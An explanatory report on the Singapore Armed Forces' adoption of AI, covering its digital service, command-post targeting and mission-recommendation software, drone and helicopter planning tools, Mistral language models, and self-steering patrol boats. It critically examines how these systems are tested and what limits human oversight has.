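# How the Singapore Armed Forces Use Artificial Intelligence in Operations and Command

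## Why the SAF turned to AI, and who builds its systems

The Singapore Armed Forces (SAF) is the military of Singapore, an island city-state at the southern tip of the Malay Peninsula. It has four services: the Army, the Republic of Singapore Navy (RSN), the Republic of Singapore Air Force (RSAF) and, since October 2022, the Digital and Intelligence Service (DIS), which handles intelligence, cyber defence and digital technology. The Ministry of Defence (MINDEF) sets policy for all four. The SAF relies mainly on conscripts. Young men serve full time as national servicemen and can be called up again afterwards, and the SAF can mobilise about 250,000 of these former conscripts.

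Over the past decade, the SAF has introduced artificial intelligence (AI) into its airbases, uncrewed patrol boats, and command-post software that finds targets and proposes missions.

### A small country with fewer conscripts

The official case for technology starts with Singapore's geography. In *Speech by Minister for Defence, Mr Chan Chun Sing*, the defence minister, Chan (2026), told Parliament that Singapore has no hinterland to give early warning of an attack, and no room to fall back, regroup and return. Its air and sea routes to the rest of the world all run through other countries' space. This leaves Singapore little time to react. Chan's predecessor, Ng (2022), had made the same point in *Speech by Minister for Defence, Dr Ng Eng Hen*, arguing that Singapore has to recognise threats early because it has less space in which to react. Software that sorts sensor data faster than a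 team of analysts would appeal to planners who reason this way.

The other shortage is people. Chan argues that Singapore's population is too small for a professional or volunteer force ever to be large enough, so conscription stays. But the pool of conscripts is shrinking. In a 2019 summary of its plans, MINDEF wrote that it had designed the SAF of 2030 and beyond for a smaller pool, allowing for a one-third fall in manpower supply after 2030. The SAF's magazine, Pioneer, and *SAF 2040* (Lim and Li, 2024), by two analysts at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore, both place the same fall "by 2030". The discrepancy probably matters little, because men enlist at around 18 and the conscripts of 2030 had already been born when MINDEF made its projection.

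Singapore's total fertility rate, the average number of children a woman would have at current birth rates, fell to a record low of 0.87 in 2025. At that rate, every 100 residents today would have 44 children and 19 grandchildren, according to *No change in number of NSFs in leadership roles* (Wong, 2026). Boys born in 2025 will reach enlistment age in about 2043.

MINDEF has responded by trying to get more out of each person. In its 2019 summary, it promised a new warship, the Multi-Role Combat Vessel, with about half the crew of a modern frigate, and more unmanned craft for the Army, Navy and Air Force. Chan told Parliament in February 2026 that unmanned platforms still need people, though of different types, and that he would rather call the machines "remotely piloted". In November he told newly graduated specialists that the SAF would keep training about as many commanders as before,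 even from smaller cohorts, because it is moving to smaller units that fight further apart. The infantry battalion that the SAF unveiled in October 2026 fits this pattern. Wong reported that each of its rifle companies has five platoons, where older ones had three, and can call on four types of drone. So a larger share of a smaller army will be commanders, and they will have more machines and more information to handle.

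### From the Next Generation SAF to SAF2040

MINDEF's *3G SAF* divides the SAF's history into generations. The first provided basic defence from the 1960s, and the second modernised the Army, Navy and Air Force between the early 1980s and the late 1990s. The third, begun in 2004, linked the three services by network, so that troops who spot a target can report it to a command post, which then directs a weapon onto it.

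The Next Generation SAF comes after these. Ng (2017), then defence minister, set it out in Parliament on 3 March 2017. His address, *Speech by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen*, promised a cyber command of about 2,600 soldiers, a training complex costing roughly S$900 million, and a push into defence technology. This included two new laboratories, one for AI and data analytics and one for robotics, which would share S$45 million a year in seed money. Ng expected the whole programme to take 10, 15 or perhaps 20 years. RSIS (2019) summarised the ministry's priorities as countering threats in the cyber and information domains, strengthening counter-terrorism, and, "in the long-term", applying AI, data analytics and robotics to nearly all of defence planning.

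The target date shifted before settling on 2040. Ng's range of 10 to 20 years implied a date between 2027 and 2037, and in 2019 MINDEF wrote of a Next-Generation SAF "of 2030 and Beyond". In March 2022 MINDEF wrote in its summary of that year's plans that the Next Gen SAF "will take shape by 2040", and Ng spoke in that month's budget debate of completing "that SAF 2040" with a fourth service. MINDEF's *Infographic* (2024), from February of that year, is titled SAF2040, and Lim and Li also use that name for the next-generation transformation. SAF2040 therefore appears to be the same programme with its date attached, and nothing in the ministry's usage suggests a separate plan.

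The Ministry of Defence's *Innovating for SAF 2040* describes AI's role in general terms. It presents AI and machine learning as tools "to manage complexity" that depend on a "digital core" of networks, cloud computing, data architecture and cybersecurity. The SAF hopes this core will let it do sensemaking quickly and at scale, turning data from many sensors into an account of what is happening that a commander can act on.

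### The Digital and Intelligence Service

Ng's case for a fourth service in 2022 was mostly about the threat of cyberattacks. He cited the ransomware that caused fuel shortages on the US east coast in 2021 and the hacking of Ukraine. Singapore's intelligence and communications specialists had supported the other services for over 20 years, and he argued that a service of their own would give them clearer responsibility and better careers. He also said the digital force needed to grow from the equivalent of a battalion to a few brigades, perhaps a division. MINDEF's *Fact Sheet* (2022), issued with the speech, listed AI, cloud computing and data science as technologies that a dedicated service could concentrate on.

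Three years later, the emphasis had shifted towards AI. In *Remarks By Minister For Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen*, Ng (2025) described the new service as part of Singapore's preparation for military AI and named applying new technologies, "particularly AI", across the SAF's operations as one of its main priorities. Some of this is surely hindsight, and Ng was addressing a roundtable on AI, but the DIS has reorganised itself to put more emphasis on AI.

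At its inauguration on 28 October 2022 the service had four commands on paper and a separate software unit, the Digital Ops-Tech Centre, as set out in MINDEF's *Fact Sheet* (2022) of that day. One command both ran the SAF's networks and defended them. In March 2025 the DIS split those jobs. The defenders went to a new Defence Cyber Command. The network operators became the SAF C4 & Digitalisation Command (C4 stands for command, control, communications and computers), which also took in the Digital Ops-Tech Centre and the SAF AI Centre, according to MINDEF's *Fact Sheet* (2025). That leaves the five commands in DIS's *Our Commands*:

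| Command | Main work |
|---|---|
| Joint Intelligence Command | Intelligence for early warning and for decisions in SAF operations |
| SAF C4 & Digitalisation Command | Networks, software and AI for MINDEF and the SAF |
| Defence Cyber Command | Cyber defence of MINDEF and the SAF, and support for national cyber defence |
| Digital Defence Command | Protection against electronic attack, and psychological defence |
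| DIS Training Command | Training in intelligence, cyber and digital skills |

The SAF AI Centre has the most direct responsibility for spreading AI. MINDEF set it up in 2024 to speed up adoption and build the SAF's own expertise. MINDEF's 2026 recruitment notice, *AI Senior Developer*, describes a job leading developers who build "prioritised AI products" and, when needed, going out to support the units that use them. The Digital Ops-Tech Centre covers software more broadly. MINDEF planned it as a quick response force for new operational needs, with specialists rotating between the centre and operational units, according to its *Fact Sheet* on preparations for the new service. MINDEF's *Fact Sheet* (2023) scheduled the centre's opening for 2024.

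Conscription is part of the manpower problem, but it also supplies the SAF with technical staff. Under the Digital Work-Learn Scheme, conscripts who sign up for four years write software and build AI applications for real operations, and earn half the credits for a computing or data science degree at Nanyang Technological University. The DIS also draws on former conscripts with civilian careers in technology. By March 2025 it had placed about 500 of them in its two newest commands, according to Ng (2025) in *Speech by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen*.

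The training command took longest. MINDEF had expected it in 2023, but the DIS inaugurated it on 6 November 2026. It has schools for intelligence, imagery, open-source work and cyber defence, and more will follow in 2027, according to AsiaOne's *SAF's Digital and Intelligence Service launches new training command* (2026). Lianhe Zaobao's *国防数码防卫与情报军新设训练指挥部 教军人用AI提取情报* (2026) reports that personnel will learn to use AI to analyse large volumes of data and identify emerging threats. The service's Open Source Unit is likely to use these skills. It monitors news of military developments and natural disasters for SAF commanders, according to AsiaOne's *President Tharman makes inaugural visit to Digital Intelligence Service's Open Source Unit* (2026).

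The DIS uses AI in its own work too. For a national cyber defence exercise in 2025, its test centre built a tool that suggested routes an attacker might take into a network, and the exercise planners refined the suggestions into full scenarios. The centre is also experimenting with AI agents, programs that carry out a chain of tasks on their own, to search for anomalies after a breach. MINDEF's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the source for both examples, doesn't report how many of the tool's suggestions the planners kept or how many anomalies the agents missed.

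### Who builds what

The DIS is one of several organisations that build the SAF's systems. MINDEF's *Organisation* describes how the work is divided. The ministry's Future Systems and Technology Directorate writes the long-term research plans, pays for research and tests new concepts with the SAF. DSO National Laboratories (DSO), the country's largest defence research organisation, does research and development. The Defence Science and Technology Agency (DSTA) develops and buys the systems the SAF uses. A smaller body, the Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies, supplies cybersecurity and secure digital tools.

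In practice, these roles overlap. DSO, DSTA and the Navy designed and integrated the Navy's unmanned vessels together, and each of the four services has its own innovation unit, according to Chan's (2026) *Written Reply by Minister for Defence Chan Chun Sing to Parliamentary Question*. The Air Force's is RSAF Agile innovation Digital (RAiD), an in-house team for software, data analytics and AI. Chan counts the defence technology community and the local defence industry as two more "arms" of Singapore's defence, alongside the four services. He says Singapore keeps so much of this work at home because some capabilities, especially classified ones, are not for sale.

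The SAF also works with outside partners on AI. In May 2023 the DIS signed an agreement with AI Singapore, a national programme that the state's National Research Foundation launched to build up the country's AI research and talent. According to MINDEF's *AI Singapore and the Digital and Intelligence Service Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2023), the DIS wanted to use the programme's project scheme and apprentices to put techniques such as large language models into operation. In the same year Singapore and France established a joint laboratory for defence AI, which the National University of Singapore and the French National Centre for Scientific Research lead. An agreement with the United States on data, analytics and AI followed in 2024. Ng has also named Google, Microsoft, Oracle and the Singaporean firms Ensign InfoSecurity and ST Engineering as partners. Oracle has a contract to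 develop a cloud environment for MINDEF. A defence technology summit in March 2025 led to more AI partnerships with private firms, according to GovInsider's *Singapore’s defence sector sees more coordinated efforts in AI and cybersecurity* (2025).

It is hard to judge what these partnerships have produced, because Ng and MINDEF announced their aims but did not name a system in service that came out of any of them. Ng was wary of the sellers, warning in March 2025 against being "enticed by hype or false hope", and made the DIS responsible for steering the SAF to the right tool for each task.

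### Three things that go by the name of AI

Singaporean officials use "AI" and "smart" for at least three kinds of software that fail in different ways, which makes it harder to pick the right tool.

A trained model learns its behaviour from examples rather than hand-written rules. To make one that recognises vehicles in drone video, developers feed it thousands of labelled pictures and adjust its internal numbers until its guesses match the labels. Large language models learn from text in a broadly similar way. Reinforcement learning, also named in the AI Singapore agreement, works by trial and error against a score. A model's output is always a best guess, and it can fail without warning when conditions differ from the examples, such as in haze or when an enemy changes its camouflage. Any assessment of a trained model should therefore cover how often it is wrong and what data was used to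 measure that.

People set the goal and limits that determine how an optimising or rule-following algorithm behaves. Given six targets and four aircraft, such a program can search the possible pairings for the one with the least flying time. It does not identify the targets itself, so its mistakes come from bad inputs or from a goal that leaves out something the commander cares about.

Then there is plain digitisation, which moves a paper process onto a screen. RAiD's QualiFly did this for the steps by which Air Force Engineers qualify for their jobs, and cut the time from six months to four, according to Chan. That is a large gain, and nothing in his description involves a machine making a judgement. (To be fair, Chan offered it as an example of innovation and did not call it AI.)

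Many systems combine all three, and official descriptions often don't specify the mix. Ng gave Parliament an early example in 2017. About 1,500 commercial ships sail through Singapore's waters every day, and the Singapore Maritime Crisis Centre used a program "with Artificial Intelligence embedded" to build a signature for each ship from many sources, including social media, and flag departures from it. In 2015 this method identified a possible ISIS supporter aboard a tanker, whom Singapore then barred from coming ashore. Either a trained model or a list of hand-written rules about routes and crew names could do that job. Nor can the false alarm rate be judged from one success. If the program wrongly flagged 1 per cent of ships, officers would have to check 15 innocent vessels every day.

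The same goes for a swarm of drones that DSTA and DSO tested in Australia in 2025, which rapidly produced three-dimensional maps of the terrain. Stitching overlapping photographs into a map is largely geometry. Dividing the ground among the drones is an optimisation problem, and recognising objects on it would normally take a trained model. Of these three tasks, Chan's reply to Parliament mentions only the mapping.

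Some of this vagueness is deliberate. The SAF "does not disclose every capability we develop or deploy", Chan told Parliament in February 2026, and it chooses to announce acquisitions when disclosure is operationally useful. The public therefore knows mostly about systems that MINDEF chose to show, and the absence of a type of system from its announcements is only weak evidence that the SAF does not have it.

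## The command post: AI that finds targets and proposes missions

The Command and Control Information System (CCIS) is the software that runs the command post at Exercise Forging Sabre, and MINDEF has publicised it at each edition since 2021. The exercise rehearses what the SAF calls sense and strike, which means finding targets, choosing weapons for them and hitting them. The SAF held the first edition in 2005 and the tenth in September 2025. Recent editions have used Mountain Home Air Force Base in Idaho, United States, where the airspace is more than 20 times the size of Singapore and crews can fire live weapons. In 2019 about 80 commanders and staff ran several missions at once from the command post, according to MINDEF's *Why Forging Sabre is one of SAF's most complex exercises* (2019).

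Software took over parts of their work gradually. In 2017 DSTA's programs were already working out target locations from the video of the Heron 1, a large surveillance drone, and helping commanders judge bomb damage, according to MINDEF's *DSTA Developed Networked Command and Control System* (2017). Two years later DSTA trained AI models to mark possible targets on the same video and added a program that used the terrain and available routes to predict where a moving vehicle would go next, according to MINDEF's *DSTA-enhanced Command and Control System Boosts SAF Sense-Strike Capability* (2019). The big addition in 2021 was advice on what to do about a target. MINDEF's *SAF Harnesses Artificial Intelligence and Data Analytics* (2021) presents this as a way to shorten the sensor-to-shooter cycle, the steps from detecting a target to striking it.

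### One mission, from detection to strike

The fullest public account of the CCIS at work comes from a demonstration that the SAF gave journalists on 6 September 2021, eight days before that year's exercise began. Mahmud (2021), in *Command and conquer*, followed one mission on the screen. The division of labour was roughly this:

| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Plots flight plans for the Heron 1 drones and lays their video over a map | Commanders choose the areas to watch, using earlier intelligence |
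| Detect | Flags a moving object as a new target | An image analyst studies the video and confirms that the object is an enemy |
| Propose | Lists two ways to strike, with scores | A commander clicks "recommend" |
| Choose | Shows the chosen aircraft on its new course | The commander picks an option |
| Fire | No role described | Commanders give the firing order |
| Check | Posts a damage assessment from drone video | A commander announces that the target is destroyed |

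One option was an F-15SG fighter carrying a bomb, which was close by but on its way to another mission. The other was an Apache helicopter with missiles, a little farther out. A diagram compared them on chance of success, effect on other missions, survivability, timeliness and use of resources. The commander chose the jet, and the drone video soon showed a bomb hitting a truck.

Lieutenant Colonel Ray Lee, whose branch worked with DSTA on the system, told Mahmud that commanders must stay involved, for instance by giving firing orders, because dropping a bomb near people requires care. The officer directing the air side of the exercise also told Teo (2021), in *Smarter, More Integrated Fighting Force*, that the software does not replace commanders' decisions and should free them to think about the next wave of threats.

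That mostly fits what Mahmud saw, but the commander chose between two options that the software had selected. A commander who distrusted both would have to go back to the map and check fuel, weapons and positions by hand, which is the slow work the CCIS is meant to remove. The demonstration also involved only one truck. Lee asked journalists to imagine the problem "five-fold", and at that scale the image analyst looks like the weak point, because software can flag objects faster than a person can study them. In any system of this kind, human approval may be a weaker check at such speed.

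### How weapon-to-target matching works

The SAF has not published its matching algorithm, but its engineers have described the inputs. According to DSTA's *Forging Ahead* (2021), DSTA built the recommendation engine from data on what each asset can do, the environment (such as terrain) and the exercise's scenarios. Sim Jian Ping, who led the team, said they had to understand the SAF's procedures before they could "codify" them. Teo adds that the scores depend partly on what users enter. The engine sounds more like an optimising program than a trained model, although MINDEF and DSTA simply call it AI.

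An invented example shows what such a program can do that a hurried person might not. Assets A and B can each strike one target, and each number is the chance that the strike succeeds.

| | Target 1 | Target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Asset A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Asset B | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Sending A to target 2, with a 0.8 chance of destroying it, and B to target 1, with a 0.7 chance, destroys 1.5 targets on average. The natural approach of taking the best single pair first averages only 1.1, because it sends A to target 1, for 0.9, and leaves B with target 2, for 0.2. Swapping the targets lowers A's chance by 0.1 but raises B's by 0.5.

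There are only two ways to pair two assets with two targets, and anyone can check both. With ten of each there are more than 3.6 million, but a computer can still find the best one almost at once. The case for using software for this task therefore seems very strong.

But which plan is best depends on the value assigned to each target. Suppose target 1 is a rocket launcher about to fire and target 2 is a parked truck. If the launcher matters exactly three times as much as the truck, both plans score 2.9, and if it matters more than that, the plan that looked naive becomes the better one. Someone has to decide how much more the launcher matters before the plans are scored, and a commander who sees only the finished ranking may not notice that decision.

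The scores are another weakness. The SAF knows its own aircraft's fuel and weapons precisely, but survivability depends on the enemy's air defences, which it would know only in part during a war. Before the 2021 exercise, DSTA tested the CCIS on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the command post. The SAF then tried it against simulated enemies in Idaho. Both are sensible tests of whether the software runs and whether staff can use it, but they are weaker tests of the scores because the SAF and its engineers helped create the scenarios as well as the software.

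DSTA reports that commanders told its engineers afterwards that they had confidence in the CCIS. MINDEF has not said how much time the system saved or how often commanders rejected its recommendations. DSTA is more specific about what went wrong. For one operation, the engineers had to make the CCIS available on laptops that were not powerful enough to run it alongside other systems, so they streamed video of its screen to the laptops. A separate prototype, which helped strike teams compile mission data and check for collateral damage, behaved unexpectedly during live missions, and its developers had to fix it on the spot.

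### Computer vision and collateral damage in 2023

For the next edition, the DIS joined the exercise as a full service for the first time and worked on the detection step. It developed new computer vision models with DSTA and other defence engineers to find and classify objects in the Heron 1's video. MINDEF's *Ex Forging Sabre 2023* (2023) describes how these models feed an Intelligence Analysis System inside the CCIS, which also displays a target's past travel, its heat signature and a forecast of its movement. *Singapore validates enhanced AI-infused combat system at US wargames* (Rahmat, 2023) reports that staff can drop a digital pin on a target, which every other CCIS user, including aircrew in strike aircraft, can then act on. The command post can also send pins to the drone's crew to show them where to look.

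In *Fighting smarter, harder at Exercise Forging Sabre* (Teo, 2023), Captain Dion Michael Chan of the DIS said that the team constantly monitored the models' performance and used each day's data to improve them for the next. This probably made the models better in Idaho. It is much less clear whether they also got better at finding vehicles in a Southeast Asian town or forest, since neither looks much like Idaho. MINDEF reports that in the same exercise, small drones flying lower confirmed targets under foliage that the Heron 1 may not have been able to see. Retraining can't help a model find a vehicle that the camera can't see. MINDEF hasn't published what share of real targets the models found or how many false alarms they raised.

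The 2023 upgrade also let the CCIS plan one mission against several targets, which is where matching is most useful. The system now took live weather into account, warned of conflicts between flight paths, and displayed in three dimensions the space a weapon would pass through, so that commanders could keep other aircraft out of it.

Another new algorithm marked zones on the map where a strike would "significantly limit collateral damage", and MINDEF said that it had also improved its estimates of such damage. This could make strikes safer, particularly if the alternative is a tired officer making estimates by hand. But an estimate of collateral damage depends on both how far a weapon's effects reach and who is within that distance. Tests on a bombing range can measure the reach quite well, but they can hardly check the estimate of who is nearby, since the people who would be at risk in a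 city aren't there. A marked zone may also look equally certain on a screen whether the information about civilians is a minute old or a day old.

### Drone tasking and software changes in 2025

The SAF brought 24 small drones to Forging Sabre in 2025, up from 11 in 2023, including three commercial types new to the exercise. The CCIS gained an Advanced Combat Management System to assign them. De Souza (2025), in *Ex Forging Sabre ramps up use of unmanned assets*, likens the system to "ride-hailing for drones". Its algorithms weigh the priority of each target against the location of available drones, then suggest a plan, which commanders use to instruct the drones' operators. The system mostly extended earlier planning tools to more drones of more types. The CCIS plotted Heron 1 routes in 2021, and in 2023 a module planned the deployment of drones to keep a continuous watch on the battlefield.

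Assigning camera drones to areas is the same kind of matching problem as assigning weapons to targets. A poor match usually does less harm with drones, because a drone sent to the wrong place can be recalled. It still matters indirectly, because the CCIS can't detect anything in an area that no drone is watching.

DIS analysts assessed threats and supplied intelligence for the 2025 strikes, according to MINDEF's *Exercise Forging Sabre 2025* (2025). The Star's *Singapore Armed Forces showcase air-land integration at Exercise Wallaby 2025* (2025) reported that the service also joined the Army and Air Force that autumn for an integrated strike exercise in Australia, with more than 400 personnel and over 100 engineers.

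The other novelty in Idaho was RAiD, the Air Force's software unit, whose developers connected new sources of data to the CCIS and changed its software while the exercise was running. Defence minister Chan Chun Sing praised this way of working in MINDEF's *Exercise Forging Sabre 2025 Showcases the SAF’s Adaptability and Hones Multi-level Integration* (2025), because it brings in new capabilities "without having to wait for the next exercise cycle". RAiD had done something similar a year earlier at Exercise Wallaby, the SAF's annual exercise in Australia. It had nine days to build a tool that shows drones, helicopters and restricted airspace on one screen and alerts operators when an aircraft strays. AWS's *How the Republic of Singapore’s Air Force has redefined airspace management*, a blog post by the cloud company that hosts the tool, credits it with cutting decision times "from minutes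 to seconds". (Confusingly, RAiD named this one the Tactical UAV CCIS. AWS mentions AI only as something that the cloud could make possible later.)

Chan has a point, because a two-year upgrade cycle looks far too slow against an enemy who changes tactics every week, as both sides have done in Ukraine. But faster upgrades leave less time for testing. When the prototype misbehaved in 2021, engineers were standing next to it and the enemies weren't real. MINDEF has not described what checks a change must pass before commanders rely on it in a live mission. For software that proposes strikes, those checks seem at least as important as how quickly RAiD can write it.

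### Two planning tools at Exercise Wallaby

Exercise Wallaby produced two of the few published figures for time saved in this field in October 2026. The exercise, the SAF's largest abroad to date, ran from 6 September to 2 November in Queensland with about 6,000 personnel, according to AsiaOne's *Exercise Wallaby 2026* (2026). The Air Force tried a planning system for helicopter missions and an app for calling in air strikes, as Wong (2026) reported from the exercise in *RSAF trials AI-enabled tools that speed up mission planning*.

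Two or three planners used to spend two hours working out a helicopter's route on paper maps, reading the contour lines and allowing for weather and troop positions. With the Helicopter Decision Support System, this takes 20 minutes. Separate software agents each process one kind of data, and an "orchestrator" layer combines their results into a draft plan, which a person must approve. Major Ho Leong Hock, one of RAiD's developers, said that slow planning had sometimes made pilots miss the best time to fly and go in worse conditions. If so, faster planning can make flights safer even when the route is no better.

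The 20 minutes measures only planning time, though, not the quality of the plan. A fair comparison would give the same missions to human planners and to the software, and have pilots judge the routes without knowing which was which. The system had also supported only five flights, and the developers improved it after each one, so no single version had much of a record. Five flights could also miss a fairly common fault. If the software produced a bad route one time in ten, there would still be a 59 per cent chance of five good ones in a row.

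The system's "agents" are probably unlike the large language models that now write software, because Lieutenant-Colonel Cai Weijun, the project lead, said that adding machine learning was the next priority. The developers describe the present system as a "white box", meaning that operators can follow how it reached a route. The plan is for it to learn from the routes that crews accept, change or reject. This could help, because pilots know a lot that isn't on the map. But it could also teach the system which routes pilots will tolerate when they are short of time, and those may not be safe. Depending on the learning method, operators may also find it harder to follow how the system reached a route.

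The app, Digitally-Aided Close Air Support, helps coordinate air strikes that support ground troops. Before a strike, the ground force and the strike controllers go through a 12-step checklist, which includes judging the strike's likely effect, checking that the aircraft can get in and out safely, and reading back the coordinates. They used to do this by voice. Hills could block the radio signal, and an Apache pilot told Wong that long strings of latitude and longitude got jumbled and led to rounds of clarification. The app sends the information as data and shows pilots where friendly and enemy forces are. It shortens coordination time by 50 to 80 per cent.

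Wong describes no trained model or recommendation in the app, which appears to be mainly digitisation. That may be an advantage, since sending a coordinate as data removes a whole class of mistakes without relying on a model's prediction. The Army has also experimented with keeping the radio call and using language processing to turn it into text and plot the target automatically, according to Shephard Media's *Singapore Army tests AI in tactical and command post C2 systems*. Soldiers can then keep talking as before, but a misheard digit can still end up on the map.

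The percentages for the app are also incomplete. Without a starting time, a cut of 80 per cent could mean a saving of one minute or twenty. The Air Force did not say how many coordinates were wrong before and after the app was introduced, although fewer mistakes may be its main benefit. It is also unclear what happens when somebody types in a wrong coordinate at the start. The app will pass on the error unchanged, whereas the old read-back was tedious but made two people look at the same number.

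The app and the CCIS are also vulnerable to jamming, because both need working data links, which a capable enemy would attack early. MINDEF said that Forging Sabre 2025 would show that the SAF could keep operating under electronic warfare, but it gave no figures, and Wong's report has none for the two new tools. A planning system that runs on a laptop might lose only updates on weather and troop positions. The strike app would no longer serve its purpose, and crews would have to go back to using the radio, if it still worked, with a checklist they had practised less.

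### Generative AI for commanders

Large language models are a newer and much less visible part of this work. The named example is Gaia, an assistant that DSTA conceived in 2023 and unveiled in September 2025 for staff across MINDEF and the SAF. Malay Mail (2025) reported that DSTA can swap the underlying language model to suit the task. Gaia retrieves information, drafts reports and helps answer policy questions, according to a report carried by Magzter, a digital newsstand. These are mostly office tasks, but DSTA says it will keep tuning Gaia with real data so that it can also support daily decisions and operations.

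The main partner for command decisions is Mistral, a French AI company. In March 2025 it agreed with MINDEF, DSTA and DSO to develop models that help with sensemaking and decisions "in areas such as mission planning" (Asia Pacific Defence Reporter, 2025). The partners planned to adapt Mistral's existing models and build a new mixture-of-experts model. Such a model contains many smaller networks but uses only a few of them for each piece of text, so it needs less computing power than its size suggests. The SAF can run Mistral's models on its own computers, cut off from the internet, which the partners consider critical for defence.

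DSO and Mistral have since built the new model, with language data sourced through AI Singapore. Mistral's *Building sovereign defense AI* reports "leading performance in its class" on tests of Southeast Asian languages, enough to meet DSO's threshold for operational use. The company gives no scores and does not say what the threshold was. Skill in Malay or Thai would help an intelligence analyst read large numbers of intercepted messages, but it is weak evidence that the model can help plan a mission, where a fluent paragraph with one wrong grid reference is worse than none. In April 2026, Mistral (2026) was still describing the mission-planning work in terms of its aims.

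DSTA and Mistral have also agreed to develop AI agents and methods to evaluate, monitor and govern them, according to Asia Pacific Defence Reporter. The evaluation methods may be harder to develop than the agents. In the 2021 demonstration, a commander had to compare two aircraft on five scores. If an agent gathered the intelligence, picked the sources and wrote the plan, the commander would have far more to check, mostly in steps not shown on the screen.

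## Patrol boats, drones and smart airbases

Software steers the Navy's newest patrol boats with nobody aboard to correct it, whereas in the command post it generates suggestions and a person decides.

### Patrol boats that steer themselves

In March 2018 MINDEF announced that the Navy was developing three types of unmanned surface vessel (USV), crewless boats that steer themselves or take commands from a remote operator. Two types would find and destroy mines. The third would "eventually take over" patrols of the Singapore Strait from crewed ships, which could then work farther from home. The Navy now calls the third type the Maritime Security USV. It is 17 metres long, can exceed 25 knots and can stay at sea for over 36 hours.

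More than 1,000 ships pass through the strait every day, so avoiding collisions was the main engineering problem. According to MINDEF, DSO, DSTA, the Navy and ST Engineering's electronics arm had worked on it since 2008, when they started developing an experimental boat called VENUS.

Koh (2021) describes how the resulting Collision Detection and Collision Avoidance system works. An operator ashore plots a route on a screen. As the boat follows it, the system combines data from the boat's sensors with charts, satellite positioning and the identification signals that ships broadcast. It predicts where nearby vessels are going and, if one is on a collision course, computes a manoeuvre to avoid it. Then it brings the boat back to its route without waiting for the operator.

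The manoeuvre must also follow the international rules for preventing collisions. When two vessels meet head-on, for example, both should turn right. A boat that turned left to avoid the other ship's predicted path might still hit the ship, because the other captain would be turning right, into the same water.

MINDEF called this software an "Artificial Intelligence-driven system" in 2021 and a "rules-based system" in 2025. Tham (2025), in *Navy's unmanned vessels patrolling S'pore waters*, combined the two terms as "rules-based Artificial Intelligence". The engineers studied years of traffic records to design it, but none of the descriptions suggests that a model learned to steer from those records. The part that chooses manoeuvres is probably a rule-following algorithm. That is reassuring, because engineers can inspect the rules and other captains can predict how the boat will move.

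The Navy moved slowly from tests to patrols. It ran laboratory simulations for nine months, then tested at sea with a safety crew for another nine. In March 2021 it began a further sea trial with four boats and expected to finish it that year. Operations started in 2023 with two people aboard each boat, and the Navy removed the crews in January 2025. Colonel Thung Yee Meng, who commands the flotilla, said the Navy had used the time since 2023 to fine-tune operations and study how the boats interact with other vessels.

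According to DSTA's *Making Waves in Maritime Security* (2025), no global standard existed for testing uncrewed patrol boats, so DSTA and the Navy wrote their own framework, borrowing from other kinds of autonomous vehicles. Naval News' *Singapore USVs begin uncrewed patrols in busy waterways* (2025) reports that they consulted the French arms procurement agency, the Pentagon's AI office and a Dutch maritime research institute.

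The published results are good. MINDEF's *The Republic of Singapore Navy’s Unmanned Surface Vessels Progressively Operationalised* reports 12 million simulated kilometres without a collision, "equivalent to 26 years of real-world testing", and more than 1,000 hours of autonomous running at sea in which nobody needed to intervene. (The 26 years assumes a single boat doing about 28 knots day and night. At an ordinary patrol speed it would be longer.)

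Even a long simulation can leave out conditions the USV would meet at sea. Tham reports that the engineers used real traffic data, but if the simulated ships only followed recorded tracks, they could not react to the USV as real crews would. And if the simulator gave the algorithm every ship's position, it did not test whether the sensors could detect a small wooden boat in heavy rain.

The sea trials covered day, night and all weathers, so they are a better test of the sensors, but 1,000 hours isn't very long. If the boats needed help once every 333 hours on average, they would still have about a 5 per cent chance of completing 1,000 hours without any. Four boats at sea around the clock would accumulate 333 hours between them in three and a half days, so the published record is too short to confidently rule out a fleet that needs help twice a week. This might be tolerable as long as an operator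 is watching and can take over in time. Nearly two years of patrols should have produced a much longer record, but the Navy does not appear to have published it.

DSTA seems to regard USV sensing as unfinished. In January 2026 it agreed with Korean Register, a body that certifies ships, to develop a framework for testing "AI-based perception algorithms" and other USV technology, according to MarineLink's *DSTA, Korean Register Advance Verification and Validation for Autonomous Maritime Systems* (2026).

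### What the two operators control

Two people ashore run each boat. According to Tham, one sets the mission and plots the course. The other, the team lead, controls the audio warning system, the 12.7 mm gun and a laser dazzler, which temporarily disorients people with bright light.

MINDEF explained this division in a footnote to its 2025 fact sheet. The boats "are capable of autonomous navigation", while people remotely operate the "operational systems, e.g., audio warnings". Audio warnings are an odd example to choose, because the same fact sheet lists a gun among the boats' equipment. Tham is clearer, reporting that the operator controls the guns remotely and can fire both warning and "engagement" shots.

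Rahmat reported in *Singapore begins uncrewed deployments of MARSEC USV* that the Navy had been validating the boat's "navigation and engagement algorithms", but did not explain what the engagement algorithms do. They might keep the gun on a target as the boat rolls, or work out how to intercept a suspicious vessel. In either case, a person would still fire the gun, but would rely on software to aim it or to get the boat into position.

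MINDEF has not said what happens if a boat loses its link to shore. Presumably it could still avoid other ships but could not fire. That is the safer arrangement, but it would also make jamming an easy way to disarm the boat.

The Navy compares the two operators with the 23 people who crew a Littoral Mission Vessel, its main modern patrol ship. The real saving in staff is smaller, because a boat that stays out for 36 hours needs several shifts of operators, and the figure of two leaves out the engineers who maintain it. A 30-tonne boat also can't do some of a warship's jobs, such as sending a team aboard a suspicious ship.

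That may be why the USVs have not replaced crewed patrols as the 2018 plan foresaw. They work alongside crewed ships, and Thung spoke of them taking over many maritime security tasks "tomorrow". The Navy is still buying crewed patrol ships. It launched the first of four on 1 October 2026, and they will enter service from 2028. *Singapore navy launches new patrol vessel that can combat unmanned threats* (Devaraj, 2026) gives its crew as 40, ten more than on the much smaller ship it replaces.

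### Mine-hunting and the Navy's other projects

The two mine-hunting USVs from the 2018 plan have taken longer. The Navy tested prototypes, and in 2021 fired a mine-disposal system from an unmanned boat. It started building the operational version in November 2025 and expects to introduce it from 2027, according to the Republic of Singapore Navy's *RSN Begins Construction of Mine Countermeasures Unmanned Surface Vessels (MCM USV)* (2025). A single design will carry either a towed sonar to find mines or the disposal system to destroy them. One boat can survey while another destroys mines, whereas a crewed minehunter has to do the two in turn, with at least 30 people aboard near the mines.

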